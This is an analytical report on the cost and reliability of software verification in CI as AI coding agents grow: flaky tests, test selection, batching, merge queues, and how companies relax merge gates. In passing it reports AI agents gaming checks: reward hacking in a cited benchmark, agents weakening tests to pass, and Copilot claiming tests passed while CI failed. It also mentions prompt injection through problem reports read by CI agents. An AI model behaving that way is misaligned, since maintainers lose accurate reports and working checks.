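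Rerunning tests many times makes sense only if a team can repeat a single test cheaply. Some tests are expensive to repeat because they need special hardware or a long set-up. A team that can only restart whole jobs also pays to rerun many tests it didn't need to repeat.

### False alarms at larger scale

Reruns made up 0.63% of test executions at CQSE, but they take a larger share of machine time at some big companies. Google reported in 2017 that about 16% of its tests had some flakiness, and its publications from 2017 and 2019 reported that reruns used 2% to 16% of its testing resources. SAP spent 10% of the testing time for its HANA database on reruns, according to a 2023 study. Microsoft estimated in 2015 that investigating a test failure cost $9.60 on average, whether or not the failure was real. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's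 2024 report that flaky failures caused 3.5% of the company's CI runs to fail.

False alarms can far outnumber real failures. In *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021) collected about 1.2 million test failures from 2,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and classed 81% of them as false. Chromium's CI reruns a failed test two to five times and lets the build continue if any attempt passes, so these failures didn't block any changes. However, some tests that failed on every attempt had been flaky in recent builds, which suggests the reruns missed some false alarms.

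*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence from smaller organizations, using 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Of these builds, 3.2% ran more than once, but about two-thirds of those reran only because a maintainer had to approve them before they could start. Developers reran the rest, about 1.1% of all builds. Of the builds developers reran, 67.73% contained a job that both passed and failed on the same code, which is about 0.7% of all builds. The true share is probably higher, because this count misses false failures that nobody reran.

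Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the false failures that Ge and Zhang identified, so repairing every flaky test would still leave about a third of them. Network problems caused 15.8%, and trouble obtaining outside components caused 6.3%. Among the flaky builds, 29% needed more than one rerun before the result changed.

A build that was rerun used about five hours of machine time on average across all its jobs and attempts, which would cost about $1.80 at GitHub's rate for two-core Linux. The delay is probably the greater burden. The median time from the start of the first attempt to the end of the last was two hours, compared with two minutes for builds that ran only once. The two hours include the wait before someone started the rerun.

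False alarms may also slow merging. In *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) found that pull requests with restarted builds took a median of 48 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for others. But complex projects have more restarted builds, and their changes may take longer to merge anyway, so flakiness probably explains only part of the difference.

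### How reliable are agents' tests?

Agents can add tests much faster than people, so it matters whether their tests are flakier. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. It scanned Python code for patterns that often cause flakiness, such as fixed waits, random numbers, use of the system clock and access to files. Agents' tests had a "candidate rate" of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for people's. The abstract gives 0.41 for agents, based on a random sample the same size as the human group.

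A candidate is a test that looks flaky but may not be, since a test can wait on purpose or open a file safely. Confirming that a test is flaky takes repeated runs to see whether its result changes. The paper describes a plan to run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times but gives no results. It defines the candidate rate both as the percentage of tests with a suspicious pattern and as the number of such patterns in a file. The second definition fits the data better, since no single pattern has a prevalence above about 6%. On that reading, agents' files contain about 45% more suspicious patterns, mainly random values and file access. Part of the difference could be due to their files being longer.

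Berndt and colleagues gave existing test files from four database systems to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, asked for additional tests, and ran each new test 30 times. For SAP HANA, about 0.3% of the passing new tests were flaky, compared with 0.07% of the existing ones. For MySQL, the rates were 0.18% for GPT-4o and 0.71% for Mistral, compared with 0.61% for existing tests. DuckDB had no flaky tests before, and the two models produced 89 between them, out of about 158,000 that passed. These numbers are small, and the SAP HANA results rest on only 11 flaky tests. Of the 115 flaky tests the models wrote across all four systems, 72 relied on the database returning rows in a particular order, although the query didn't sort them.

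The models also copied flakiness from the tests they were given. When the researchers added a line to existing tests that made them fail half the time, GPT-4o copied the line into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. Mistral did so in 78% and 58%. A team with a flaky test suite may therefore get more flaky tests from a model, so it makes sense to repair the old tests before generating new ones.

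Today's agents are far more capable than these models and can run the tests they write, but a single run reveals very little about flakiness. Even 30 runs have a 99% chance of exposing a flaky test only if it fails at least 15% of the time. A test with CQSE's median false-failure rate would pass all 30 runs more than 99% of the time, so many flaky tests will get through any affordable screening.

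### Automatic repair

Models can also help with repairs. Uber's FlakyGuard first runs a flaky test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and records which functions the program calls. A model then picks out the relevant functions, suggests a cause and edits the test. If the edited test passes as many runs as it took to reproduce the failure, FlakyGuard sends the repair to a developer.

Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced the failure in 798 and produced repairs for 380. Developers accepted the repairs for 197, or 18% of the tests it attempted. The system is still useful because each accepted repair spares a developer most of a tedious job, but it leaves most flaky tests for people to deal with and gives them some bad repairs to reject.

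A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs without any repair, so passing that many doesn't prove that a repair worked. A repair can also stop the false alarms by weakening the test. In one example, a test failed because it sometimes finished before the program had made a required call. A model given only the test code made the call optional, which stopped the failures but left the test unable to detect a missing call. Developers told the researchers that they did not want such repairs. FlakyGuard is also allowed to edit only tests, so it can't repair an intermittent fault in the product and may silence the test that found it.

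### When an agent meets a false alarm

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often false failures mislead agents, but agents must run into them regularly. An agent that runs the example suite of 1,100 tests four times in a session has about a 36% chance of seeing at least one false failure. It may then waste time changing correct code, or weaken a good test to make it pass.

*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) reports that models without special training struggled to recognize flaky tests from the test's code and gave inconsistent answers. Part of the problem is that the test's code may not contain enough information. A fixed wait is visible in the code, but recognizing that a test lacks proper set-up or clean-up requires knowledge of the program it tests.

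An agent in a real project can use more information than this. Haben and colleagues trained a classifier on details of each failure, such as error messages and how long the test ran, and its verdicts correlated at up to 0.95 with those from Chromium's reruns. But the classifier learned from the rerun results, so it will tend to repeat their mistakes. An agent can also rerun the test. This will expose many false alarms, but an agent that keeps rerunning until the test passes can also dismiss a real intermittent fault.

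## Skipping, batching and overriding checks

An organization can spend less on checks by skipping the tests least likely to find anything, testing several changes in one run, or merging changes even though a check failed or never ran. Each of these lets through some faults that would otherwise have been caught at that stage. The savings are worthwhile only if few faults get through or something else catches them soon afterwards.

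### The rule for a single check

The rough rule for when to stop checking left out false alarms. With them included, a check is worth running when

$$p \times L > c + q \times i$$

where $p$ is the chance that one run catches a fault, $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it at this point, $c$ is the cost of the run, $q$ is the false-alarm rate and $i$ is the cost of investigating a false alarm. This $p$ combines two terms of the rough rule, since a fault has to be present and the check has to find it.

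Suppose a run costs 2 cents, enough for a little over three minutes on GitHub's two-core Linux machine. Suppose also that 0.5% of runs give a false alarm and that each investigation costs $5.67, as at CQSE. The right-hand side is then 2 cents for the machine plus 2.8 cents for false alarms, or 4.8 cents in total. If catching a fault saves $500, the check pays for itself when $p$ is above 0.048/500, or about one fault caught per 10,000 runs.

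The number of runs the check can take to catch one fault and still break even is proportional to $L$. It has to catch a $5 fault about once in 100 runs, and a $50,000 fault about once in a million. Waiting time matters as much. If the check also holds up a developer for one minute, at a dollar a minute, it has to catch a $500 fault about once in 480 runs. The same test can therefore be worth running overnight but not while a developer waits for it, which is a good reason to move a slow test to a later stage before considering deleting it.

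The $p$ in the rule should count only faults that no other check would catch. If two tests always fail on the same changes, running the second catches no additional faults, however often it fails.

### Why p and L are hard to know

It is hard to tell from a test's record whether its catch rate is above a threshold of one in 10,000. Suppose a test has run 10,000 times without catching a fault. If its true catch rate were 3 in 10,000, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test could be worth three times what it costs. Ruling out a rate above the threshold with the same confidence takes about 31,000 runs without a catch. At 100 runs a day, that is more than ten months, and the code will have changed a lot by then.

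False alarms make the records less reliable. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,065 test failures from 50 months of work on JabRef, an open-source reference manager, and found that more than 90% were flaky. It also studied three large projects in which 39% of the failing tests had no earlier failure on record, so a team that chose tests by their failure history would have had no reason to run them.

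Agents make old records a weaker guide. Most of the records describe people's mistakes, and agents may make different ones, which may change with each new model. Agents also run some tests before they submit a change, so those tests will rarely fail in CI and may look useless there, even though they catch faults in the sandbox. Agents may also find ways around tests. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, in which 13.8% of attempts involved reward hacking, meaning the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

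$L$ is no easier to estimate. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, used an average cost for every defect at Microsoft because nobody can know how severe a defect is before it occurs. They also note that a defect gets harder to trace as more changes follow it. If a team's agents merge 100 changes a day where people used to merge ten, a defect that goes unnoticed for a day is followed by ten times as many changes.

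### Skipping tests by expected cost

Herzig and colleagues designed a system called THEO that applies a version of the rule to each scheduled test run. It estimates two costs and chooses the cheaper option:

$$\text{cost of running} = 0.03\,t + P_F \times 9.60$$

$$\text{cost of skipping} = P_D \times 4.20 \times h \times e$$

Here $t$ is the length of the test in minutes, and the machine costs 3 cents a minute. $P_F$ is the share of the test's past runs that gave a false alarm, and $9.60 is Microsoft's average cost of investigating a failure. $P_D$ is the share of past runs that found a defect, $h$ is the number of hours the defect would go undetected, and $e$ is the number of additional engineers it would affect, at a cost of $4.20 per engineer per hour.

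For example, a ten-minute test might have run 100 times, found seven defects and given four false alarms. Running it again costs 30 cents for the machine and an expected 38 cents for false alarms, or 68 cents in total. Skipping it has an expected cost of 29 cents for each engineer-hour of delay that a missed defect would cause. The test is therefore worth running if a missed defect would delay at least three engineers for an hour.

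THEO keeps separate records for each configuration and branch, because a test may find many defects on one branch and none on another. It runs each combination of test, configuration and branch 50 times before it can skip that combination. But a test that finds a defect in 1% of its runs has a 60% chance of finding none in the first 50, and THEO would then estimate the cost of skipping it as zero.

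The design therefore requires skipped tests to run later. In Windows and the business software Dynamics, code moved through several branches toward the main one, and THEO could skip a test on an early branch only if the same test would run on the same change later. Office had a single branch, so every test had to run at least every third day.

Herzig and colleagues simulated THEO by replaying more than 37 million past test runs. The table rounds the amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

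| | Windows | Office | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period replayed | 11 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| Defects caught later than before | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Saved on machine time | $1,568,000 | $77,000 | $20,000 |
| Saved on investigating false alarms | $62,000 | $105,000 | $2,338,000 |
| Extra cost of late defects | $12,000 | $75,000 | $310,000 |
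| Net saving | $1,617,000 | $106,000 | $2,048,000 |

Skipping Windows tests mostly saved machine time, because those tests ran for a long time. In Dynamics, however, 99% of the gross saving came from not having to investigate false alarms. Repairing the unreliable tests might have saved much of that money without delaying the discovery of any defects.

None of the delayed Windows defects reached the main branch, and 71% of them got past only one branch. But a replay can't capture how developers would have reacted to late defects. It also assumes that a test that once caught a defect would catch it again on a later branch, which is less certain for intermittent faults. Much of the result depends on the later full run, since a team that skipped the same tests without one would have no second chance to find the defects.

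### Predicting which tests will fail

THEO doesn't look at what a change contains. Most other methods start from the files it edits and look for tests related to them.

The simplest way to choose which tests to run is to follow dependencies. Google's system finds every test that depends, directly or indirectly, on the edited files. This is safe as long as the dependencies are complete, but a change to a widely used file can affect millions of tests. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues) analyzed a month of results from early 2016, covering more than 500,000 changes and about 5.5 million test targets. A target is a test or group of tests that Google builds and runs as a unit. Of these targets, 91.3% passed at least once and never failed. Excluding flaky targets, only 1.23% ever revealed that a change had broken something or fixed it. The paper's introduction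 describes this figure as a share of test executions, but its table shows it is a share of targets.

Tests more than ten dependency steps away from the edited code hardly ever broke. Files that changed often, or that three or more developers had recently edited, caused more breakages. In a separate set of slides, Google calculated that 96% of changes didn't alter any test's result, and that for the rest, a perfect method could skip more than 98% of the selected tests. That is an upper limit calculated in hindsight, since nobody can tell in advance exactly which runs are redundant.

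Facebook trained a model on its past test results to make this prediction and put it into production. The model roughly halved the machine cost of testing code changes, while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and only one has to run to expose it. If the model missed each failing test independently 5% of the time, it would let through a change that failed three tests about once in 8,000 times, and a change that failed only one test once in 20. The 99.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misses faults that only one test catches. It also excludes faults that the full suite would miss.

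*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) describes an earlier machine-learning test selector that used test outcomes, the distance between edited files and tests, and file statistics such as the number of authors. The paper's own approach replaces much of this with a more direct comparison of tests and modified files. Like the Google researchers' approach, it does not rely on records of which lines each test executes, because they can take too long to collect on a large project.

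Jungwirth and colleagues' model learns from commits (saved sets of edits) in which developers changed a test and the program's code together, instead of from failure records. If people often edit the checkout code and a certain test in the same commit, the two are probably related, and the test is worth running when the checkout code changes again. Flaky results can't affect this evidence, and new users don't have to collect months of test results first.

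The evaluation tested the method on BMW's autonomous driving software, the code-quality platform Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. It measured how early the failing tests came in each method's ordering, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect order close to 1.

| Method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
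| Learning from failures, without failure rates | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Learning from tests and code that changed together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Running recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Failure records still give the best results when they are clean, as they were here because the researchers had confirmed the failures with extra runs. When the researchers deliberately corrupted more than a tenth of the training labels, the new method did better on BMW and Teamscale. The new method looks like the better choice for a company with many flaky tests and few old results.

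The method has a weakness that matters for the shop with two copies of its shipping rule. In both of the BMW commits where it did worse than chance, the failing test covered a large part of the program and had not changed during the study. A test that ran the checkout and the invoice program together would probably be similar. It would be far from the edited line and would rarely fail or need editing, so a selector could easily skip it in the one run where it was needed. If agents add or edit tests out of habit with every change, the pairs the method relies on may also become weaker evidence of which tests matter.

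### Testing several changes at once

Even good test selection couldn't keep up with Google's volume. Its developers were committing a change every second on average, and its system ran about 150 million tests a day. Memon and colleagues explain that the cost of testing grew with the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, both of which were rising steadily. If both double, the cost quadruples. Agents can raise both, since they write tests as well as code.

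Google responded with batching, which means testing several changes together and separating them only if the group fails. At busy times, it took a snapshot of the code about every 45 minutes and ran every test affected by any change since the last snapshot. At one change a second, each batch would contain about 2,700 changes. A test affected by five of them ran once instead of five times. Batching caused delays, which Memon and colleagues saw reach nine hours when machines failed or ran out of memory. *What Breaks Google* describes a later arrangement in which Google runs some tests before a change merges and the more comprehensive ones in batches afterwards.

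The saving depends on how often changes fail. Suppose a team tests $n$ changes in one run and, if that run fails, tests each of them separately. Let $p$ now stand for the chance that a single change fails, and assume failures are independent. The batch passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. Every batch needs one run, and a failed batch needs $n$ more, so the expected number of runs is $1 + n(1-(1-p)^n)$. Dividing by $n$ gives the number of runs per change:

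$$\frac{1}{n} + 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If changes are tested in batches of five, and each change in a failed batch is retested individually, the average number of test runs per change is 0.43 when 5% of changes fail and 0.96 when 25% do. At 72 cents a run, testing 100 changes costs about $31 at the lower failure rate and $69 at the higher one, compared with $72 without batching.

| Changes that fail | Runs per change, batches of 5 | Runs per change, batches of 10 | Best batch size | Runs per change at best size |
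|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 18% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 35% | 1.08 | 1.09 | No batching | 1.00 |

Under this method, no batch size saves any test runs if the failure rate is above about 31%. In the older study of Java projects on Travis CI, 18% of test runs failed, so batching would save at most about a fifth of them. A team whose agents submit changes that often fail will therefore get little from batching unless the agents test their work first.

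Batching also delays good changes when others in the batch fail. In a batch of five where each change has a 5% chance of failing, a good change has a 19% chance of needing a second run because at least one of the other four failed. At a 25% failure rate, the chance is 68%.

False alarms also make batches fail. If one run in ten fails falsely, as in the example suite of 1,100 tests without reruns, the number of runs per change at a 5% failure rate rises from 0.43 to 0.50. But real failures may cluster. If one agent repeats the same mistake in all five changes in a batch, only that batch fails, so fewer batches fail overall than the formula predicts.

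Batching also gives slightly different evidence from checking each change separately. Two changes may each pass alone but fail together, and separate runs would miss the conflict. Or one change may repair a fault in another, so the batch passes, but the fault reappears if someone later removes the repair.

### Merge queues

A merge queue tests each change on top of everything due to merge before it, so every version of the shared code has passed the tests. The simplest queue handles one change at a time, so if each test run takes 12 minutes, it can merge at most 120 changes a day.

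*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes Uber's SubmitQueue, which ensures that every build step succeeds for each version of the main branch and can handle thousands of changes a day. Uber built it because when the main branch breaks, other developers see failures they didn't cause or build on code that someone later removes. Uber says more than 4,500 engineers now rely on the system every day.

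To merge faster than one change at a time, a queue has to test later changes on the assumption that earlier ones will pass. Suppose changes A, B and C are waiting. The queue can test A, A+B and A+B+C in parallel. If all three runs pass, the changes merge after a single wait. If A fails, the other two runs are wasted, and the queue has to test B again without A. Covering every possible combination of passes and failures in advance would take seven runs for three changes and 1,023 for ten, so a practical system runs only the most likely combinations.

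*Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) compares several of these systems. SubmitQueue predicts which changes will pass and uses the code's structure to find changes that can't affect each other, so it can test them separately. Aviator, a commercial service, builds on the same idea and skips tests based on predictions that are too unlikely to be useful. GitHub's and GitLab's queues test a fixed number of changes in parallel, which the paper describes as a poor fit for teams with uneven workloads or high failure rates.

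High failure rates hurt a queue for the same reason they hurt batching. The run for the fifth change in line is useful only if the four ahead of it pass. All four pass 81% of the time at a 5% failure rate, but only 32% of the time at 25%. A company can pay for more wasted runs or let changes wait longer. Adopting Uber's approach may also require rebuilding much of its CI around a more sophisticated build system. The same paper proposes reordering the pull requests in the queue as a cheaper alternative, and reports significant gains without substantial changes to existing CI. This makes sense because a change that is likely to fail does less damage at the back of the queue than at the front.

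### Merging without a passing check

The methods described so far have explicit rules about which checks to skip and when to run the skipped ones. Many open-source projects merge agent-written changes that have not passed their checks, and they may have no plan to run those checks later.

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,819 merged pull requests by four agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Codex). The data runs to August 2025 and covers projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They scored each developer by the share of a project's closed pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

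| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged agentic pull requests | 5,759 | 1,060 |
| Average number of checks run | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| No checks run | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Checks failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Checks succeeded | 43.1% | 51.2% |

The percentages imply that about 1,200 of the 6,819 pull requests, or 18%, merged without any check. Peripheral developers' changes were much more likely than core developers' to merge unchecked. This may be because core developers have to maintain the code afterwards and know which checks matter. But the two groups also work on different tasks and in different projects, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

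In one example, from Microsoft's Fluent UI library of interface components, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of tests to a new framework, and CI failed. Copilot replied that all the tests were now passing, but CI failed again. After several more attempts the main CI run passed, and the developer accepted the change with two other checks still failing. In another project, a core developer found that Copilot's change had failed a formatting check, fixed the formatting and merged only when every check passed.

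These figures don't measure carelessness directly. A project may have no CI, or may have set it to ignore changes to documentation, where a check would catch little. Cynthia and colleagues point out that a failed check may have nothing to do with the change. The success and failure rates also leave out roughly a fifth of the outcomes in each group. The study has no comparison group of changes written by people, so it can't show whether developers are laxer with agents' work than with their own. It does show that developers often merge changes despite failing or missing checks, even in fairly popular projects.

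### Gates at OpenAI and Stripe

Some companies have deliberately loosened the checks that code must pass before it is merged. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months, three engineers, later seven, used the agent Codex to produce about a million lines of code and merge roughly 1,500 pull requests. The repository has "minimal blocking merge gates", so few checks can hold up a change. The team often deals with flaky tests in follow-up runs and lets work continue. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing.

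Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them. In the rule for a single check, these conditions raise the cost of a blocking check and lower $L$. Lopopolo adds that the policy would be irresponsible at low throughput, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in tools. The team has removed barriers to merging but still verifies its work with tests, custom linters that enforce the structure of the code, agents that review each change, and a separate running copy of the product for each change.

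The policy suits this product better than it would suit many others. Its users were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, so an escaped defect probably did little harm. A quick correction also helps only if someone notices the fault and its effects can be undone. Corrections could also take a lot of time. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code, until it gave most of that work to agents. The post is good evidence of what the team does, but because Lopopolo gives no defect rate, it is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

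Stripe, the payments company, instead limits how many times an agent can try to pass CI. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that work unattended and produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week. People review all of these pull requests but write none of the code. Before an agent submits a change, a fixed step runs linters repeatedly until the problems are gone, which avoids CI runs that would fail over formatting. CI then runs the relevant tests out of more than three million. If some fail, the system applies any automatic repairs it has, and the agent gets one chance to fix what remains. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the person who requested the change.

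Stripe justifies the limit by the tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), computing power and time that each round uses, and expects each further round to achieve less. If machine time were the only cost, a third round would often be worth trying. At 72 cents, it would pay for itself if it had a one-in-seven chance of saving an engineer five minutes. Stripe's runs may cost much more than that, and the model's work adds to the cost. But sending the change back uses developer attention, which the first part of Stripe's *Minions* lists among the company's most constrained resources.

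The limit doesn't excuse a change from its checks. It determines when an agent has to stop and a person takes over.

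## How agents multiply checks, and what sandboxes add

Stripe gives an agent two CI runs before a person takes over. Without a limit like this, one merged change can use far more test runs. An agent may attempt a task several times in parallel and submit only the best result. In each attempt, it runs tests, edits the code and tests again before any pull request (PR) exists. Once the PR is open, every further push starts CI again. Some PRs never merge, and the cost of testing them has to be spread over those that do.

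Suppose an agent makes $a$ attempts at a task, with $s$ test runs in each, and submits one attempt as a pull request that goes through $k$ CI runs. If a share $m$ of pull requests merge, the number of test runs per merged change is

$$\frac{a \times s + k}{m}$$

With one attempt, four test runs in the sandbox, six CI runs and a merge rate of 71.5%, there are 14 test runs per merged change. With three parallel attempts, there are 25.

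The values for $k$ and $m$ come from two studies of AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests from 2025. In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) found 208,843 workflow runs for 33,596 pull requests, or about 6.2 each. These pull requests had 2.6 commits on average, so each commit started more than two workflows on average. Some of those workflows may only have checked formatting, so six runs of the full test suite per pull request is probably a high estimate.

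The merge rate comes from *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026), in which 24,014 of 33,580 pull requests were merged. Among pull requests that didn't change the CI configuration, the rate ranged from 41% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. A project would therefore check about 2.4 Copilot pull requests for each one it merged, but only 1.2 from Codex. The agents worked on different tasks in different projects, so these rates don't show which agent was better.

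There seems to be no good public data on how many parallel attempts agents make, but the tools increasingly encourage parallel work. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes a new GitHub app that runs agents across several repositories at once. Agents also leave behind branches that never become pull requests. A project that runs CI on every push pays for tests on those branches, even though they don't appear in pull request counts.

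### Growth on GitHub

GitHub publishes yearly activity figures in *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. The share of all pull requests first drafted by agents rose from 17% to more than 40%. A person may have rewritten much of a draft before submitting it, so this category is broader than pull requests written mainly by agents.

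These figures imply about 108 million pull requests in March and up to 275 million in September. The number that didn't start with an agent therefore grew too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of that growth may be agents' work that people submitted under their own names.

Merged pull requests rose from a spring peak of 90 million a month to about 130 million by August, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub's commit counts are harder to use because they don't agree. In one series, monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. In another, they reached 7.38 billion in September, more than five times the count a year earlier.

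CI use has grown quickly as well. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said that GitHub Actions ran 500 million minutes a week in 2023 and 1 billion in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Partway through a week in early April 2026, it had already run 2.1 billion. At the two-core Linux rate of 0.6 cents a minute, those 2.1 billion minutes would cost 12.6 million dollars.

Customers paid a different amount, partly because GitHub provides standard machines free to public repositories. But GitHub reports that public projects used only 11.5 billion minutes in 2025. That is about a fifth of a year's total at a billion minutes a week, so most use is in private repositories.

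CI runs also appear to be growing faster than merged changes. A chart in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) shows completed Actions runs rising from between 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million in August. The chart doesn't give the period each count covers, but its weekly dips suggest daily counts. Runs roughly quadrupled from the early peaks, while merged pull requests rose by less than half between April and August. The two comparisons cover different months, but the gap is large enough to suggest that each merged change now uses more runs.

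These runs include agents' working sessions as well as the tests that later check their work, because GitHub's cloud agent and its AI reviewer also run on Actions.

### Capacity and outages

In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for 30 times its current scale. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, says the main reason is the rapid growth of work done by agents since December. The 30-fold figure is a design target based on expected growth, not a measure of current demand.

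GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores by August and 4 million by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. It has also redesigned its code storage. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system built to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

The service has still failed often. GitHub counted 12 incidents that degraded its services in the first three months of 2026, ten in April and nine in May. The number fell to two in September, but *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight in October. These totals count a brief fault in one feature the same as a day-long failure, so they only roughly indicate how much work was interrupted.

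Some of this year's worst failures came from a lack of capacity. On August 6, a routine update briefly took some machines out of service while GitHub Actions was already close to its limit. The failure spread and lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On August 17, traffic reached a new peak, and the incident that followed lasted more than seven hours. When Actions failed again on August 26, GitHub said its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the monthly growth in Actions use.

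The merge-queue fault of April 23 was different, because it came from a bug GitHub had introduced. The queue can merge several pull requests as a group, and GitHub's squash option combines all the commits in a pull request into one. When teams used both, later merges could undo changes that had already passed their checks and merged. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories.

No code was permanently lost, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that customers had to go through their histories and restore the missing changes by hand. Their own engineers spent time checking and repairing work they had paid GitHub to do.

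Gergely doubts that agents explain all of GitHub's trouble. Data he obtained from the company shows that load rose about 3.5 times over two years, and other providers with record growth had fewer failures. GitHub was also moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud at the time, and many of its systems are more than ten years old. His argument is strong and fits the merge-queue fault especially well, but the August failures show that growth was also a problem.

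Outages delay verification without adding to the CI bill. If a team requires CI to pass before merging, it has to wait out the outage or override the requirement. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, decided to move the project off GitHub after outages repeatedly stopped him from working. One outage kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours.

Outages also cause false alarms. During one 40-minute period on July 25, 60% of Actions runs failed with an infrastructure error.

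### How often agents' runs pass

Ghaleb examined 99,930 completed workflow runs for agents' pull requests. The success rate was 75.59% when the change edited the CI configuration and 74.87% when it didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Among changes that didn't edit the configuration, Codex had the lowest rate at 64% and Cognition's Devin the highest at 81%.

A run may fail because of a false alarm, or someone may cancel it because a newer version is ready, so an unsuccessful run doesn't always indicate a fault. Shah and colleagues excluded canceled runs and kept only those that agents had started. About 81% of the 61,837 runs in their sample passed. Copilot's pass rate was 93%, compared with 69% to 75% in Ghaleb's data, and Codex's was 94%, although from only 180 runs. Both studies used the same collection, so such large differences mean that neither ranks the agents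 reliably.

Codex also had the highest merge rate in Ghaleb's data despite having the lowest rate of successful runs. Projects clearly don't treat every failed run as a reason to reject a change, and many of the failures may have come from optional checks or earlier versions of the code.

Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more pull requests from agents tended to have a lower share of passing runs. The rank correlation was −0.34, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Heavy use of agents could cause more failures, for instance if people have less time to guide each agent. But busy repositories also tend to have larger test suites and more complicated workflows, which would produce the same pattern. The study doesn't control for these differences, so the correlation is weak evidence that agents cause more failures.

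A failure rate near 25% affects the verification budget whatever its cause. If changes fail that often, batching saves almost nothing, and each failure may lead to another push and another set of runs.

### Agents inside the pipeline

Some projects also run agents in CI. A workflow can start an agent to review a pull request when someone opens one, or to sort a problem report when it comes in. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) searched about 197,000 active repositories and found such workflows, or configuration for them, in the history of 6,345 (3.2%). Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%.

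Of the workflows still in place in October 2026, 38.4% were mainly for review, 34.4% for sorting incoming reports, and 5.7% for writing code. Most of these workflows therefore add a check or an administrative step to each change, along with a charge for the model.

These agents read text that strangers can write, so an attacker could hide instructions in a problem report. Among workflows that start from a report or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly limit what the agent's access token can do. Another 327 workflows use a trigger that can give code from outsiders access to the project's secrets, and only 55% of those restrict who can activate it. These figures cover only settings declared in the workflow file, so a project may have other protection.

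An estimated 20% of projects remove these workflows within three months, and 44% within a year. Ogenrwot and colleagues can't tell how many found the agents too expensive or unhelpful. Some may have moved the workflow to another repository, which looks the same in the data. Some removals were also decisions by one organization, such as when the software company Pulumi removed the workflows from 33 of its repositories together.

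### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox has to stop an agent's code from damaging other systems while giving the agent enough of the real environment to test its work. Providing a realistic environment often costs more than isolation, which is now cheap.

The lightest common sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own files and network settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the machine. A container can start in under a second and needs little memory beyond what the program uses. However, an attacker who finds a flaw in the shared kernel may be able to escape the container.

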